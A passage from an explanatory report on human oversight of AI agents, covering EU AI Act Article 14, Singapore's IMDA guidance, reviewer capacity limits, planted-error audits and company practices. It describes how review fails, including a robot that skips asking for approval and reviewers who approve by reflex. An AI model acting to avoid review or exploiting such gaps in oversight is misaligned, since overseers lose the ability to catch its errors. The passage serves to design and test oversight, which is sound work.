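and would approve the grasp if the robot asked. Asking costs 100. The robot expects her to approve, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. Both would do better if she treated the request itself as a warning.

The more selectively the robot asks for review, the stronger a warning its request is. If it asked as selectively as Overman and Bayati's agent, a request would raise the probability of danger from 30 to about 92 per cent, and the reviewer should stop the grasp. But if only 1 per cent of grasps were dangerous, an equally selective request would raise the probability to only about 20 per cent. That is below the 34 per cent above which she should stop the grasp, so on the request alone she would still approve it. She needs the robot to send the evidence too, such as a picture of the bracket.

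An agent can ask only about problems it has noticed, so the firm still needs a fixed check of the extracted table to catch the false 540.

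## How laws, official guidance and users set the amount of review

A firm isn't always free to decide how much to review. A law may require it to have a person oversee the system, official guidance may recommend approval before certain actions, and employees who use an agent may turn off its approval requests. Rules also differ in how precisely they set the amount of review. A rule that two people must check every case sets the amount, but a firm that only has to match its checks to the risk must still work it out. If a rule only requires somebody to oversee the system, one tired employee who can stop it might be enough to comply.

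### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, requires companies that put "high-risk" systems on the market (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

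The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to reject or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

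A reviewer can know that she trusts the system too much and still approve her fortieth report of the evening without reading it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to a requirement for effective oversight. A tester can press the stop button to see whether the system halts, but to learn whether a reviewer would press it when she should, the tester has to give her cases with known errors at her normal pace. The problem also arises outside Europe. The paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among countries that already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though in less specific terms.

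For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight by a person with certain powers, but it requires only that the amount of review be "commensurate". It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

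Suppose each of the two people would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm the same false match in 4 per cent of cases. Checking separately prevents one person from simply endorsing the other's verdict, but they still look at the same two photographs, and the same likeness may mislead them both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, they would both confirm 12 per cent of false matches. The rule also sets no minimum time for each check.

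EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement by treating it as disproportionate. A false match there can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception covers some of the cases where a second opinion would matter most.

### One system or several

Article 14 refers throughout to "the high-risk AI system" and doesn't mention systems made of several models. Suppose a company uses a chain of models for recruitment, which the Act generally classes as high-risk. One model extracts qualifications from 400 applications, another scores them, and a third presents the best 20 to a recruiter. The extractor misses one applicant's foreign degree, and that applicant drops to 150th place. The recruiter can reject any of the 20 and stop the chain at any time, but nothing prompts her to look at the 150th applicant.

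If the chain counts as one system, the duty to let overseers detect anomalies is a good reason to show the recruiter some of the extractor's work or a sample of the rejected applications, though the article doesn't explicitly require either. If the extractor is a separate product from another company, it is less clear who has to make its mistakes visible, and to whom.

X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. According to IMDA, it also trains users to recognise that its agents can misinterpret unusual career paths. This training should help, but only with applicants whose records the recruiter opens.

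The power to stop or reverse also becomes harder to apply. If the recruiter stops the scoring model after another model has emailed the rejections, the harm continues. Wang and colleagues found that an agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31 per cent of their failed multi-agent runs, and that none of the responses removed the faulty state. Their sample contained only failures, so it is weak evidence of how often responses work.

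### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework for agents is guidance for organisations, not a law. In the January 2026 version, IMDA recommends human approval for the irreversible actions described earlier and for high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare or changes to sensitive data. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, and suggests letting users set their own limits, such as an amount above which they must approve any purchase.

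These recommendations help a firm choose which cases to review, but the number of cases depends on how the firm applies them. IMDA's example of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. A firm that delivers within one town would rarely see such a route, while one that also serves remote farms might see several every morning. The rule also flags cases for being unusual rather than wrong, so it wouldn't catch the false revenue of $540 million.

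The form of approval can also depend on the request. IMDA thinks a yes or no is enough for a simple request, such as access to a database. For a plan, letting the person edit the text before the agent starts may be more productive. The May 2026 version, which draws on comments from more than 60 companies, suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. Writing one takes time, so a firm that adopts the suggestion can review fewer cases with the same staff.

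The newer version also recommends refusing an action by default when nobody can be reached to approve it or when no approval policy covers it. Without this default, an action that needs approval can go ahead without it while the only reviewer is asleep.

To check whether reviewers are paying attention, IMDA suggests tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. A low override rate may mean that they are approving by reflex, but it may also mean that the agent is good. If *p* is the share of proposals with an error, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change, the override rate is

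*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Careful and poor review can produce the same override rate. Suppose reviewers never change a correct proposal. They will override 1 per cent of proposals if 1 per cent contain an error and they catch every one, or if 10 per cent contain an error and they catch one in ten. In the second case, 9 per cent of proposals go ahead with an error. Response times are also ambiguous, because a quick decision may mean that the case was easy or that the review was poor.

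IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. If most of the team approves by reflex, the reviewer who stands out may be the only careful one.

### Whose agents they are

In the examples so far, the firm could usually put a reviewer wherever it wanted. Reid and colleagues show why this may not last as firms connect their agents to other people's. They sort systems into three tiers, according to the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, such as those of a marketplace, but each governs its own agents. In open environments, no central authority governs the interaction, and a firm's agent may deal with agents the firm doesn't know.

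If the firm runs all four models in the filing chain, it can check any handoff, read every log and stop any model. If it instead buys the table of extracted figures from a data company's agent through a marketplace, it can still check the table against the filing. But the marketplace's rules determine whether the firm can see how the agent produced the table or pause the agent.

If the figures come from an unknown agent on the open internet, the firm can do little except verify or refuse them. It has no right to see the logs and cannot make the owner correct the source, so it may receive the false 540 again next week even after discovering the error. The firm has more reason to review figures from an unknown agent, but its reviewers can examine less of the process that produced them.

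Reid and colleagues treat a firm and the supplier that runs an agent for it as jointly deploying one agent, so buying an agent from a supplier doesn't necessarily change the firm's tier. The tier changes when that agent starts dealing with agents that somebody else governs.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses software from other companies that comes with its own agents. IMDA reports that MSD by default confines each agent to the software it came with, because suppliers may not have tested how the agents behave across other systems. The restriction rules out some useful automation but leaves MSD with fewer agent interactions that its own staff can't inspect.

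### Letting review limit the agents

Reid and colleagues don't prescribe an amount of review either, because they offer a selection of controls and let the firm choose. Their proposal for reviewer capacity comes closest to doing so. A firm sets the largest load a reviewer can sustain for each level of risk, then monitors the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors reviewers detect. If the load exceeds the limit, the firm must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, rather than approve cases faster.

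This reverses the usual relation between agents and reviewers. Suppose a firm's reviewers can handle 40 high-risk cases a day and its agents produce 60. The queue grows by 20 a day and reaches 100 after a five-day week, unless the reviewers start to skim. Pausing the agents that produce a third of the cases cuts the load to 40 a day. Slowing the agents works only if they then produce fewer cases a day, because the queue keeps growing if the same 60 arrive two hours later.

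Reid and colleagues also propose sorting actions by risk. An automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review any action that is high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Any one of these five properties is enough to require review, so people could have to review a large share of actions. If each property applied independently to 10 per cent of actions, 41 per cent of all actions would need review. The share would be lower if the properties tend to occur together, as they probably do when an agent makes a large payment to a new supplier.

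Used together, the two controls set the amount of review. The risk rule determines which actions need human review, and the capacity limit determines how many of those actions the agents may take in a day.

Firms can plant errors to test whether the resulting reviews catch anything. Reid and colleagues suggest using both invented errors and cases from the firm's own history. For a historical case, people first establish the right answer with plenty of time and resources, and the firm then compares this with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The comparison shows how many errors reviewers miss because of their load, but not the errors that people miss even with plenty of time. For example, if 60 historical reports contain an error, and careful examination finds 45 of them but busy reviewers find only 30 of those 45, the measured catch rate is 67 per cent and the true rate is 50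 per cent.

A reviewer could pass such a test on single figures without understanding how the models affect one another. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend giving reviewers completed runs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. A firm can then count the handoffs the reviewers overlooked. This second test may be more informative than the first for systems of several models, but it takes much longer.

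### What companies and users do

People are closely involved in most agents now in use. In a study of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues, 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Neither figure measures how many errors people stop. Human evaluation can mean scoring sample outputs before launch rather than reviewing live cases. The amount of work in ten steps also varies, since one step may open a file and another may pay a supplier.

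The IMDA framework describes how Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, uses agents to read tax returns, company reports and property documents and to draft a memo on how a customer became wealthy. This process is similar to the filing chain. People check the work at an early handoff, after the agents have assessed the documents, and must also approve the final memo.

Dayos, a business software company, set a level of review for each type of request to its IT department. It scored each type by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

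| Share of requests | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to accounts or to links between programs | An engineer approves every action |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | The agent takes no part |

For every 1,000 requests, engineers approve 300 of the agent's proposals and handle 100 requests themselves. The procedure sets a definite amount of review, but it is less certain whether that amount is right. According to IMDA, mistakes in the largest group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but the employee, who also confirmed the request, will still know what she read in the two weeks before the audit.

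In other systems, users make many of these decisions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without permission but needs permission to edit a file. That permission lasts for one session, while a developer's approval of a command can be permanent for that command or project. Users and organisations can also change the default settings, and Tencent suggests looser ones for prototypes and stricter ones for projects with access to sensitive data.

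Permanent approvals reduce the amount of review without anyone deciding to reduce it. If a developer permanently approves 12 commands in her first week and the agent then uses them 500 times, she has made only 12 decisions, all when she knew the agent least. As a safeguard, Tencent's CodeBuddy can request approval again if, for example, a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file. But a program must first recognise that the new command is suspicious.

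In IMDA's accounts, neither Dayos nor Cyber Sierra compares the errors that got through with and without human review. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra, whose agents fill in security questionnaires, reports cutting a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The software company that He and colleagues studied reviewed a falling share of its code, but its workload and AI tools changed at the same time, so the effect of review can't be clearly separated there either.

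A company like Dayos could run the comparison fairly cheaply by choosing one low-risk type of request, sending a random half of those requests to an engineer for approval, and later auditing both halves for errors.

### Reducing review as a record builds

Companies often expect to review their agents less once the agents have proved reliable. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents and another, called Howard, that answers outsiders' questions. Employees vet each outside message before Howard receives it, but the company told IMDA that it expects to stop once Howard is safe and reliable enough.

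There are good reasons to reduce review this way. When errors are rare, a review may take more effort than it saves, and reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors. They could instead spend their time on a new agent or one with a worse record.

But a record of approvals doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's work is good. A reviewer who approves everything unread gives the agent a perfect record, so a firm that reduces review after 300 approvals without a correction would reduce it soonest where its reviewers are worst. The record has to come from careful audits, and the firm should plant errors to check that the auditors would notice a problem. Complacency about reliable systems, which IMDA also warns of, can affect the managers who decide to drop a check as well as the reviewers who carry it out.

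A good record is also evidence mainly about the kind of work that produced it. Thousands of correct password resets are weak evidence about security changes, and Dayos's agent has no record of security changes because it never makes them. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these actions as safeguards improve. Dayos could collect evidence safely by letting the agent propose changes it can't carry out and comparing them with what the engineer does.

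Reducing review can also make it harder to increase it again later. People who stop checking filings gradually forget how to do it, and the firm may need them to resume at short notice. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

### When one model is replaced

Suppose the filing chain has had a year of good audits and the firm then replaces one of its four models. If the firm has audited only the finished reports, its record covers a combination of models that no longer exists. The firm can't tell how much the old model contributed to the good results, or whether the other three relied on something the old model did that the new one doesn't.

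Records of each handoff remain more useful when the firm replaces a model. If it replaces the editor, which comes last, its audits of the extracted tables, the ratios and the drafts still apply, because the editor can't affect the earlier models in a pipeline. Only the final text needs closer review. If the firm replaces the extractor, the later models receive different tables, so all the records after that point are open to doubt. In a feedback loop, even a new editor can change what the first model receives, so replacing any model can put the whole record in doubt.

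IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes start a review. Frequent changes make it hard to build a record for the system as a whole. A firm that audits 20 reports a week needs 15 weeks to collect the 300 error-free cases needed to conclude that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. A system of ten models, each replaced once a year, changes about every five weeks, so it will usually have changed two or three times before the record is complete.

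The firm keeps the answers it has already checked. If its reviewers have verified the tables from 300 old filings, it can run the new extractor on the same filings and have a program compare the results. If 12 tables differ, a reviewer examines 12 instead of 300. This tests the extractor only on old filings, so the firm still needs fresh samples. It also tests the extractor alone, so the firm would have to run the whole chain on those filings to see how the other models respond.

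A record can go out of date even if the firm replaces nothing. Cyber Sierra's agents draw on a company's policies and its earlier answers to questionnaires. During development, its engineers found that the agents sometimes gave inaccurate answers because they had used an old questionnaire based on documents that had since expired. A reviewer could have correctly approved the old answer at the time. The engineers added version numbers and expiry dates to the source information so that the agents would use only current documents.
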